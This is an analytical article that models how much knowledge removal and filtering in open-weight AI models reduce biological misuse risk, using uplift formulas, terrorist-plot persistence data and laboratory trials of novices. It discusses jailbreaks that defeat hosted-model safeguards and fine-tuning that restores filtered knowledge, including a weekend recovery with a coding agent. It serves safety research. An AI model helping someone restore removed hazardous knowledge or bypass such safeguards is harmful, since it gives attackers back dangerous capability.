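Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker already has their testing software, so the real cost could be higher for someone who has to build it. It could also be lower, because they left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and these attacks can be more powerful. They didn't check whether the answers they obtained were accurate.

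In biology, getting past the safeguards on each of the four hosted models cost far more than the computing for any recovery experiment described here. An attacker with suitable documents could therefore restore a small filtered model for much less, but it would be far weaker than the hosted models. Nobody could take the restored model away, however, whereas a company can block a jailbreak or close an account.

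## How added effort changes the number of successful attempts

The number of attacks prevented by removing knowledge from a model depends on how much effort it takes to recover that knowledge, how long attackers keep trying, and how much their chances improve with time. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) combine these factors in a formula they call an uplift model. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit.

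The model is designed for hosted assistants, where an attacker has to get past refusals, monitoring and account bans. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took part in the work. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that developers need a way to use safeguard tests to decide what to release.

### The uplift model

The model covers novices, people with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts on the threat estimate four quantities:

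- *a* is the expected number of attempts per year.
- *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- *T* is the time a person invests in an attempt. It varies from one attacker to another, and f(t) is its probability density.
- *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds.

The success curve p(t) comes in three versions: p_none if there is no assistant, p_pre if there is an assistant without safeguards, and p_post if the assistant has them. The yearly risk in each case is

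R = a × D × ∫₀^∞ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success over all attempts. Suppose half the attempts last 4 weeks and have no chance of succeeding, and the other half last 30 weeks and have a 2% chance. The average is 1%, so ten attempts a year would produce one success per decade.

The uplift from an assistant is its risk minus the risk with no assistant, R_post − R_none. The paper's printed formula for R_none contains p_pre, which must be a mistake for the curve p_none, because p_pre would make the uplift from an assistant with no safeguards zero.

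Safeguards enter the model as lost time. Q is the number of hazardous requests a novice makes per week when nothing stands in the way, and E(r) is the total time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. Then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

For example, an attacker who makes 5 requests a week needs 20 weeks to make 100. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 10 weeks, the attacker has the same chance of success after 30 weeks as after 20 weeks with an unprotected assistant.

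A developer can estimate E(r) by paying a red team to try to defeat the safeguards and measuring how long they take. In a similar measurement, AISI found that the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Its testers still found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in every system they tried.

Clymer and colleagues describe their formula as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think an uncertain model is usually better than none, but advise caution when a decision depends on its details.

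### One delay in place of many

The paper mentions filtering and unlearning as safeguards but applies the model only to hosted assistants. It does not include the adaptation to open weights that follows.

On a hosted assistant, E(r) can keep growing with every request, because the developer can fix a jailbreak or close an account. Someone who restores an open-weight model does the work once and can then ask it anything. A single up-front delay F therefore replaces E(r):

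p_post(t) = p_pre(t − F), or 0 if t is less than F

F is the time it takes to restore the filtered knowledge to the model, including finding documents, learning to fine-tune, failed runs and the final training. If F is 4 weeks, someone who spends 24 weeks on an attempt with a filtered model has the same chance of success as someone who spends 20 weeks with an unfiltered one.

Dividing the risk with removal by the risk without it gives the share of risk that remains:

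R_post / R_pre = ∫ p_pre(t − F) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ p_pre(t) f(t) dt

The number of attempts and the damage cancel out, but only if removal doesn't change them. Cancelling them is useful because experts agree least about quantities like these. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine security experts how AI would change one kind of cyberattack. The experts' answers varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chances of success.

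### What a delay achieves

The figures below are illustrative. They show how the formula behaves and aren't estimates of real risk.

Suppose the time attackers spend before giving up follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 weeks, so about 10% of those still trying give up each week, however long they have been trying. A delay of F weeks then multiplies the risk by e^(−F/10), whatever the shape of the success curve.

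The time attackers keep trying may instead follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, in which a few are extremely persistent. Doubling the time then only halves the number still trying. If success would otherwise take 20 weeks, a delay of F weeks multiplies the risk by 20/(20 + F).

In a third case, *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (Kaplan, 2012) used court records and news reports to date the start and end of 30 real plots. The estimated mean length was 270 days, with 95% of plots lasting between 33 and 750 days. An Erlang-2 distribution, which is the distribution of the sum of two exponential waiting times, fitted the data well. Under that distribution, 72% of plots last at least 20 weeks.

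The table shows how much of the risk each delay removes. The last two columns apply if success takes 20 weeks with an unfiltered model.

| Delay | Exponential, mean 10 weeks | Pareto, exponent 1 | Kaplan's plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 weeks | 3% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 4 weeks | 33% | 17% | 10% |
| 20 weeks | 86% | 50% | 47% |

The shortest delay, about a weekend, is how long Lukosiute took to undo part of Evo 2's filtering with a coding agent. The same kind of work took a research team without a coding agent closer to four weeks. No experiment has shown a delay of 20 weeks.

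The value of friction therefore depends heavily on how persistent attackers are. A month's delay removes a third of the risk if most attackers lose interest within a few months, but only a tenth if they persist as long as the plotters in Kaplan's sample.

That sample is an imperfect guide to how long people persist. Kaplan identified 35 plots, five of them without usable start dates. Arrests ended 28 of the 35, and those plotters might otherwise have carried on for much longer. But Kaplan left out plots that fizzled out, so the sample lacks the people a delay would be most likely to stop. Hardly any of the plots involved anything as technically demanding as a biological weapon.

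Persistence also differs between groups. According to NIJ, the research agency of the US Justice Department, international terrorists tended to plan over longer periods. The Family, an environmental group that set fire to a Colorado ski resort in 1998, prepared quickly and did little long-range planning.

### The floor under the risk

Removal can't push the risk below what it would be if the model didn't exist. An attacker who finds recovery too slow can ignore the model and use textbooks and the internet. The success curve therefore needs a lower limit:

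p_post(t) = the larger of p_none(t) and p_pre(t − F)

Suppose that success takes 30 weeks without a model and 20 weeks with an unfiltered one. The unfiltered model saves 10 weeks, so a delay of more than 10 weeks has no additional effect. In the exponential case, the 20-week delay in the table above would then remove 63% of the risk instead of 86%.

The limit also changes how persistence affects the result. Very persistent attackers lose less from a delay, but they also gain less from the model, since many of them would have lasted the full 30 weeks anyway. The next table gives the results for a 4-week delay:

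| Time invested | Most that removal can prevent | Prevented by a 4-week delay | Share of the model's added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 63% | 33% | 52% |
| Pareto | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| Kaplan's plots | 25% | 10% | 41% |

The delay removes three times as large a share of the total risk in the first case as in the last, but a fairly similar share of the risk that the model adds in all three. A developer deciding what to release should care mostly about the added risk, and the share removed depends mainly on how the delay compares with the time the model saves. If the model saves 10 weeks, a month's delay cancels roughly half of the harm from releasing it, and a weekend's delay cancels 3–5%.

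The real floor is probably higher than p_none. A filtered model can still plan, write code and explain a document that someone gives it, so it may help even if nobody restores the missing knowledge. If success took 25 weeks with the filtered model as released, extending the delay beyond 5 weeks would make no further difference.

### When someone posts a recovered copy

If a restored model becomes public, F shrinks to the time it takes to find a copy and decide whether to trust it. The success curve returns to p_pre, and the public model also helps people already partway through an attempt.

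Clymer and colleagues simulated a comparable event for a hosted assistant. In their simulation, misuse attempts began at random times, and then someone published a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard at once. With their example settings, the yearly risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, because even attackers with full access need time to finish. They assume that the developer would repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, before the risk crossed that limit.

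The same lag would follow the release of a restored open-weight model, but its developer couldn't withdraw it during that time. Only defences outside the model, such as DNA screening or software patches, could improve before the risk reached its new level.

How long the protection lasts matters as much as its strength. Suppose attackers would want to use a model for two years and a 4-week delay removes 33% of the risk, but someone posts a restored copy after six months. Only about a quarter of the attempts would begin before then, so the delay would remove at most about 8% of the risk over the two years.

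Attackers may also wait for someone else to release a copy of the model with the knowledge restored. An attacker who expects one next week has no reason to spend a month making one, so the effective delay is the shorter of the two times. Waiting takes no skill, and the attacker can work on other parts of the plan in the meantime.

### Where the assumptions fail

Clymer and colleagues say that some of their model's assumptions are false, but that developers can make them all conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This is harder with open weights, where some errors overstate the risk and others understate it.

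The model assumes that attempts are independent. The expected number of successes can be calculated without this assumption, because averages add up even when events are linked. But the calculation needs the right success curve for each attempt, and a posted copy changes that curve for everybody at once. Linked attempts also make bad years worse. If nearly all successes happen in the months after a copy appears, the yearly average understates the danger during those months.

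*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in quantitative safety cases. Simple ways of combining arguments often assume that the arguments are independent. For an open-weight model, a developer might argue that few people can restore the removed knowledge and that attackers will give up within a few months. Cheap, capable coding agents could undermine both arguments at once.

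**Time as the only cost.** Extra weeks may also give the police more opportunity to notice an attacker. START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016) examined American plots between 1980 and 2015, counting partial successes as successes:

| Length of planning | Plots that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Up to 21 days | 83% |
| 22–90 days | 66% |
| 91–120 days | 38% |
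| Over 120 days | 60% |

The success rate fell for the first four months but was higher among the longest plots, though there were only 16 of these. Time alone therefore doesn't explain the success rate. The number of preparatory acts was a better predictor. Plots with at most two known acts succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 23.5% for those with more than ten.

Part of that second pattern may come from how the researchers learned about the acts. Most appear in indictments, and prosecutors have good reason to list every meeting and purchase when charging people over a foiled plot. Ambitious plots also need more preparation and are harder to carry out, even if nobody is watching.

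If detection does matter, the exponential example can include it as, say, a 1% chance of arrest in each extra week. A 4-week delay then removes about 36% of the risk instead of 33%. The chance of arrest could be higher for lone attackers. *Lone actor terrorist attack planning and preparation*, a study of 55 of them, found that they were generally poor at secrecy and often revealed their motives or abilities months or years beforehand.

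Retraining a model on a rented chip is probably much less visible than buying weapons or scouting a target. Recruiting an engineer is a more obvious risk, but START found that plots with more people succeeded more often. The success rate was 50% for plots with one person and 73% for plots with four or more.

Recovering the knowledge may delay the attacker by less time than the recovery takes, because a training run continues while its owner sleeps or buys equipment. F should count only the time by which recovery postpones the rest of the attempt, which could be close to zero for someone who can do both at once. Conversely, the formula underestimates the time to success if recovery is incomplete and the restored model gives worse answers than an unfiltered one.

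The adapted formula assumes that everyone can restore the model eventually, but some people never will, and removal stops them entirely. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, treats lack of laboratory skill as the same kind of barrier and estimates the share of people in each group who could make a virus at all. In one scenario, AI help raises that share from about 1% to 11% among people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering.

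Let s be the share of attackers who can restore a model or get someone to do it for them. Then

risk that remains = s × (risk with delay F) + (1 − s) × (risk with no model)

In the exponential case, suppose a model cuts the time needed from 30 weeks to 20. If everyone can restore the model in a weekend, removal prevents 3% of the risk. If half can restore it in a weekend and half can't restore it, removal prevents 33%, as much as a 4-week delay for everybody. A safeguard that takes only a weekend to defeat can therefore be valuable if many attackers never manage to defeat it.

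Half here means half of the people who could otherwise succeed. If every attacker who can do the laboratory work can also fine-tune a model, s is 1 and the benefit falls back to 3%.

Older research on computer security suggests that the need for skill can both delay and limit attackers. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* drew on experiments in which people tried to break into computer systems, and divided their work into three phases. They had little success while they were learning, much more once they could use standard methods, and a low chance of success again when they had to invent new attacks. Recovering removed knowledge by fine-tuning mostly relies on standard methods. A safeguard that forced attackers to invent a new method would stop far more of them than one that gave them more to learn.

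McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, let the expected time to break into a system vary with the attacker's skill. They used the result to estimate how much a set of security measures would reduce risk to an industrial control system. F should also vary with the attacker's skill, because an average can be misleading. If half of attackers need a weekend and half need 20 weeks, the average is about 10 weeks. In the exponential example, before allowing for the floor, a 10-week delay for everyone would remove 63% of the risk, but this mix of delays would remove only 45%.

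Removal may discourage people from trying to make a virus. Righetti assumes that AI help would double the rate at which less skilled people try, from 0.03 to 0.06 attempts a year per million science and engineering graduates. If removal reversed that increase and also imposed a 4-week delay, it would prevent about two thirds of the risk from this group in the exponential example, compared with one third from the delay alone. The doubling is a judgement rather than a measurement, and removal would reverse it only if people knew that the model lacked the knowledge.

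A biological attack is one long project, but a criminal who restores a model's hacking knowledge can use it against one target after another. If restoring it takes 4 weeks, someone who would have attacked all year loses about 8% of the first year's attempts and none after that. Murray and colleagues modeled nine cyberattack scenarios, treating the number of attackers and the number of attempts by each as separate factors. AI increased both, along with the chance of success and the damage, and none of the four factors dominated across the scenarios.

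### How to measure the delay

F is probably the easiest quantity in the model to measure. Trials with volunteers can provide part of the success curves. Case histories such as Kaplan's give a rough idea of how long attackers persist. Estimates of the yearly number of attempts and the damage depend largely on expert judgement, at least for attacks that have rarely or never happened.

Most recovery experiments time only the training, which is the last part of F and takes the least effort. Lukosiute's figure of a weekend is closer to the full F, but it is a single case.

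A proper exercise could borrow much of its design from Clymer and colleagues. The developer would give a red team the filtered weights, a budget, internet access and coding agents, and ask the team to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one. The team should have to find the training documents itself. Some members should resemble the expected attackers, and others should be more skilled, so that the results don't understate what attackers can do. Clymer and colleagues recommend that members receive bonuses for success and hold no shares in the company, because a red team that profits from a release has a reason not to try hard.

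Nobody should restore dangerous knowledge just to measure how long it takes, so the developer could remove a harmless subject by the same method and time the team recovering that instead. The developer would have to show that documents on the harmless subject are about as scarce and as hard to judge as the hazardous ones, because a popular subject would make F look too short.

A second group should do the same tasks with an unfiltered version of the model. Both groups need time to set up a large model, so the difference between their total times is the delay that removal adds.

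The results will depend on how much feedback participants get, since a real attacker has no answer key. Clymer and colleagues consider three arrangements for testing jailbreaks: heavy penalties for wrong submissions, unpenalized submissions at a limited rate, and telling the red team the answers in advance. They use the second in their main example, accepting some loss of realism. For a filtered model, a developer could run the exercise with and without a scoring tool to measure how much of the delay comes from participants not knowing when to stop.

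The results should include working hours, calendar time, money and the number of people who gave up. Some participants will still be working when the exercise ends, and leaving them out would make F look too short. Statisticians have standard methods for such unfinished cases, which Kaplan used to allow for plots with uncertain start dates. Murray and colleagues recommend giving each uncertain quantity a range and a most likely value, then drawing random values from those ranges to see how much the final estimate could vary.

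A small exercise can measure how long people typically take to restore the removed knowledge, but it can't rule out that someone could do it quickly. If none of 20 participants succeeds, as many as 14% of similar people might still be able to, at the usual 95% confidence level. The typical delay matters for attackers working alone, but how soon a restored copy becomes public depends on the fastest person anywhere in the world who is willing to post one.

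Clymer and colleagues want developers of hosted models to keep testing after release, including by searching the internet and black markets for new jailbreaks. The developer of an open-weight model can also search for restored copies, but can apply what it learns only to its next model. Its estimate of F before release therefore has to allow for coding agents improving and computing getting cheaper for as long as people use the weights.

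## What uplift studies show about the knowledge being removed

Removing knowledge from a model can prevent at most the harm that knowledge would have caused. That harm depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with only the internet and other ordinary resources.

Uplift sets a ceiling on what removal can achieve. Let U be the success rate with an intact model divided by the success rate with the internet only. If removal took away all of the model's help and nobody restored it, the share of successes it prevented would be

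1 − 1/U

If a model doubles the success rate, removal can prevent at most half of the successes. If it raises the rate by a tenth, removal can prevent at most 9%. These limits assume that the same number of people try with or without the model. If the model also encourages attempts, removal could prevent a larger share.

A filtered model still helps somewhat. If the unfiltered model multiplies the internet-only success rate by U and the filtered model multiplies it by V, removal prevents a fraction 1 − V/U of the successes that would occur with the unfiltered model. With U at 2 and V at 1.5, that is a quarter of those successes, compared with half if the filtered model gave no help. Several groups have measured U for biological tasks, but nobody appears to have measured V.

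### Early studies of planning

The controlled studies of 2024 assessed plans and written answers. The research organisation RAND compared plans for biological attacks that people wrote with and without a chatbot, and found no statistically significant difference. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

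According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models added much to what people could already do with internet access. The 2024 results are now mostly of historical interest because the models tested were far weaker than current ones. RAND's participants also encountered refusals, while OpenAI gave its participants a research version of its model that refused less.

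### Uplift on computer tasks

Models from 2025 made a large difference to written and programming tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices difficult problems from eight tests and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Some worked with several leading models, and others had only the internet.

The study had two small groups. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, typically did one longer task each under a single condition.

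Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4-fold. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is larger because it is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with and without models. By the formula above, at most about 70% of the correct answers people gave with models depended on that access.

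Novices using models also outscored experts without them on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison favours the novices because they had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The models often did better alone than novices did when using them, so participants weren't getting all the help available. Uplift could therefore grow as people become better at using models, even if the models stay the same.

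One of the eight tests, a long virology problem, showed no uplift. The average score was 0.534 with models and 0.582 without them. Both groups received the published paper that the problem was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this meant participants mainly had to read the paper rather than search for knowledge.

If they are right, much of what the models supplied on the other tests was knowledge a person could also have got from the right document. Removing that knowledge would hinder someone who doesn't know which document to look for, but not someone who already has the document. The evidence for this is thin, because part of the instructions was accidentally left out of this test and some models refused to help with it.

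The study's abstract also reports that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting information despite the models' safeguards. The underlying analysis shows only that software found no sign of difficulty in what those participants had written, so the figure could include people who met refusals but didn't mention them.

Later models may refuse more often. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that leading closed models often declined risky biology tasks or a filter blocked the tasks. The study tested AI agents working alone, whereas a person can reword a request and try again. Removal has to work without refusals on an open-weight model in any case.

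### Uplift in the laboratory

Answering questions about biology is much easier than doing laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet.

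On the first attempt, three of the five participants with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about one time in four. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the study doesn't show what either group could have done without that help.

The pilot was more informative about how people use such advice. An earlier version of the set-up used a model with visual input and spoken output, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. Participants who used o1 said that its long answers sometimes slowed them down.

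*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a much larger trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran for the research group Active Site. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group that had the internet with language models blocked. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

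The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five harmless tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference too small to show which group was better off.

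Models did seem to help people grow cells. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). The model group also finished about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in success was larger and statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also estimated an 85.5% chance that models help at all.

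With U at 1.42, removal could prevent at most 30% of successes on such a task. At the top of the interval the ceiling would be 62%, and at the bottom there would be nothing to prevent. The table applies the formula to results from the three studies. The figures for computer tasks are the study's adjusted estimates, and the others are raw success rates:

| Task | Success, internet only | Success, with models | Most that removal could prevent |
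|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | None |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 20% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, first attempt | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | 5% | 17% | 71% |

The third row is based on only ten people. The last row covers test questions, and a person can answer many of those without being any closer to a weapon.

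The trial gave no sign that small gains multiply over a long project. Three tasks in a row, each with a gain of 1.42, would give a total gain of about 2.9, but the trial's estimate for all three core tasks together was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Perhaps the few people able enough to finish all three would have done so with or without a model.

The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. These 21 results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than 21 separate findings would be. In a separate analysis, the probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

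So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. Its planners had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. If models had raised the rate for the core tasks from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only 36% of the time. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is a fair reading, but the effect could still have been large enough to matter.

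The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately, some in simplified form. But they had only about 156 hours, and a determined attacker could spend much longer learning, since most of the plots in Kaplan's sample lasted well over eight weeks. In addition, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong.

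### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and usually learned by doing. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that a lack of skill, rather than a lack of knowledge, is often the main barrier for people untrained in biology. If so, a model that can only describe what to do gives them little help, so removing its knowledge would do little to hinder them.

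Some results from Active Site's trial support this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, which suggests people wanted to watch someone do the work. Over the eight weeks, the group with models came to find them less helpful, while the group without them became more convinced that models would have helped. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

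But the models may also have failed at the part that required knowledge. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report a reanalysis of the trial by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and looked closely at the DNA assembly task.

Before doing any assembly, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a method for joining them. A person can do this on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials asked for the correct ones. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the lab work looked like the obstacle.

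Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of them correct. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method, so only 29 had any chance of succeeding at the bench. Twelve succeeded, which is 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56.

Suppose better advice had led all 60 to a workable choice and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 of the 77 people in the model group would have completed the task instead of 12. The internet-only group did somewhat better than 12 in 77, so models would have at most about doubled its success rate. Removing the knowledge could then have prevented at most about half of the model group's successes on this task, rather than none.

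This estimate is generous because people who chose correctly were probably more careful or more able than the rest, who might have failed more often even with the right choice. Hands-on work also remained a serious obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people who made a workable choice still failed.

In a second reply, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists (2026) dispute how hard the hands-on skills are to learn. They argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to run a procedure in the right order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years.

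They accept that expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. As evidence that ordinary people can acquire those skills, they cite the roughly 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering living things.

These are the judgements of people with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not experimental results. The trial partly supports them. Its organisers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. But only one in fifteen of that group completed all three core tasks, so learning each basic skill may not be enough to finish a project in eight weeks.

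The dispute matters for removal because a model can supply only some of what a novice lacks. Text cannot give a person manual dexterity, so removal has no effect on that barrier. Jia and colleagues also describe a weaker kind of tacit knowledge, judgement that experts could write down but that is hard to find in practice. A model trained on enough scattered papers may have learned some of it. Removing this knowledge would help most, because a search engine is a poor substitute for a model that has it.

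The case for removal is weaker for basic skills. If videos and open protocols already teach these skills well, a model adds little, so removing the knowledge from it gives little protection. A novice also benefits from being able to ask a model specific questions as often as needed, but a filtered model may still provide much of that help.

The knowledge missing in the trial was how to choose pieces of DNA and a way to join them. This is standard molecular biology, which thousands of harmless laboratories use every day, so a filter aimed at the rare facts behind biological weapons would probably leave it in. Making models better at such work would increase U, but a narrow filter might let V increase almost as much. To withhold this help, a developer would have to remove a large part of molecular biology, which would make the model less useful to legitimate researchers.

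Removal could also be more effective than the ceiling allows if the filtered model gives wrong advice. The formula 1 − 1/U assumes that a filtered model is no worse than having no model. But if the model invents answers instead of admitting ignorance, a novice who trusts it may do worse than with a search engine, which would put V below 1. Zhang and colleagues argue that misleading answers may deter misuse better than refusals do, because a refusal prompts a determined user to look elsewhere. The 31 people who assembled the wrong pieces or used the wrong method show how far a wrong choice can set a novice back. However, a model that misleads attackers about biology will also mislead students, and a developer would find it hard to promote such a model openly.

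### Models released since the trial

All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the trial and handle badly worded questions much better. The team expects that a new trial could find greater uplift. Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so current open models are probably also stronger than those the participants used.

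Anthropic has reached similar conclusions about its own models. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, the company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed for a new kind of weapon. It treated a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, the same way in that model's *System Card* (2026).

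Anthropic based these conclusions on its own tests, not on whether novices succeeded in a laboratory. It also ran trials for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which people wrote virology protocols and plans for catastrophic scenarios. In one trial, biologists with doctorates averaged a score of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, though no plan was fully workable.

That result complicates the case for removal. Defenders of removal mostly have novices in mind, but the people who gained here already had the training to judge a model's answers. Some of them could probably find the documents needed to restore a filtered model's missing knowledge, or manage without the model. No published trial seems to have measured how much models help experienced biologists with lab work.

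No laboratory trial with 2026 models had appeared by early December 2026, partly because new models come out so quickly. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group whose staff include one of the trial's senior authors, notes that four new leading models came out while the trial was running. It proposes a large trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do.

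Greater uplift in a laboratory wouldn't raise real-world risk by the same factor. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated five-fold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. By the formula, removal could prevent up to 80% of the successes in that trial. But if the models caused the whole doubling, removal could prevent at most half of the outbreaks. The rest would presumably come from people and accidents unconnected to novices using models.

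### A trial that would test friction directly

None of these studies gave anyone a filtered or unlearned model, and no other published trial appears to have done so. Recovery experiments measure how quickly a model regains its scores, and uplift trials measure how much an intact model helps people. Nobody has tested whether people do worse with a filtered model, or whether they do better after restoring it. A lower score on a proxy benchmark such as WMDP isn't enough to establish either.

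A direct test would assign people at random to four groups:

| Group | Resources |
|---|---|
| Internet only | Ordinary online resources, with language models blocked |
| Intact model | The same, plus a model with nothing removed |
| Filtered model | The same, plus the filtered version, which participants can't change |
| Filtered model, recovery allowed | The same, plus the filtered model's weights, a computing budget and a coding agent |

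All four groups would have the same number of weeks. Participants in the last group would decide for themselves whether to spend some of that time restoring the model. The share of the model's added success that friction prevents would be

(success with intact model − success with recovery allowed) ÷ (success with intact model − success with internet only)

Suppose the success rates were 10% with the internet only, 20% with the intact model, 13% with the filtered one and 18% with the filtered one when people can restore the knowledge. The intact model adds ten percentage points. Filtering takes away seven of them if nobody can restore the knowledge, but only two if people can. Friction would then prevent a fifth of the added harm, and a test that didn't allow recovery would overstate the filter's benefit by five points.

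The difficulty is the number of people needed. By the usual formula for comparing two success rates, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the trial would need about:

- 200 people per group to tell 10% from 20%
- 440 people per group to tell 13% from 20%
- 6,000 people per group to tell 18% from 20%

Active Site's trial had 77 people in its larger group. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR says most of the cost is fixed and that giving recruits another model is easy. That helps when each person can use several models, but a separate group for each condition needs more people, benches and supervision.

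Researchers could learn more from each participant by measuring progress as well as final success. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the work into segments that a person can attempt even after failing the previous one. In Active Site's trial, participants who failed to grow cells could not try to produce the virus, so the later tasks yielded little information. Researchers should also record what participants do at each step, because the original count of correct choices in the DNA task proved misleading.

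Starting with computer tasks would be cheaper, because models have made the largest difference there and one person can answer many questions. If people answer 17% of questions correctly with an intact model and 11% with a filtered one, about 520 answers per group would be enough to detect the difference if the answers were independent. Answers from the same person resemble one another, so the study would need somewhat more. If people do as well with the filtered model as with the intact one even on these tasks, a laboratory trial of that filter would hardly be worth running.

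A red team could also restore the filtered model in a separate exercise that measures how long recovery takes. A laboratory group would then use the restored model from the first day. Comparing this group with one using the intact model would show whether recovery restores the model's usefulness or only its test scores. This design would not measure how many participants would have chosen to attempt recovery themselves.

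The comparison needs two versions of one model that differ only in what the developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues trained such pairs, but at 6.9 billion parameters they are probably too weak to help anyone in a laboratory. Moonshot has two such versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro but released only one. A trial with models strong enough to help therefore needs the developer's cooperation. The trial should turn off refusals in every group, since an attacker would do the same.

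The internet-only group also makes removal look more effective than it is, because a real attacker could switch to an unfiltered model. A fifth group, with access to both the filtered model and the best open alternative, would show how much of the benefit remains when attackers can switch.

For open-weight models, the trial would have to come before the release. METR proposes regular trials between releases, which works only if a company can tighten safeguards after a trial finds a problem. METR accepts that this approach fails for releases that nobody can withdraw. An eight-week trial is a long delay for a company that may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it.

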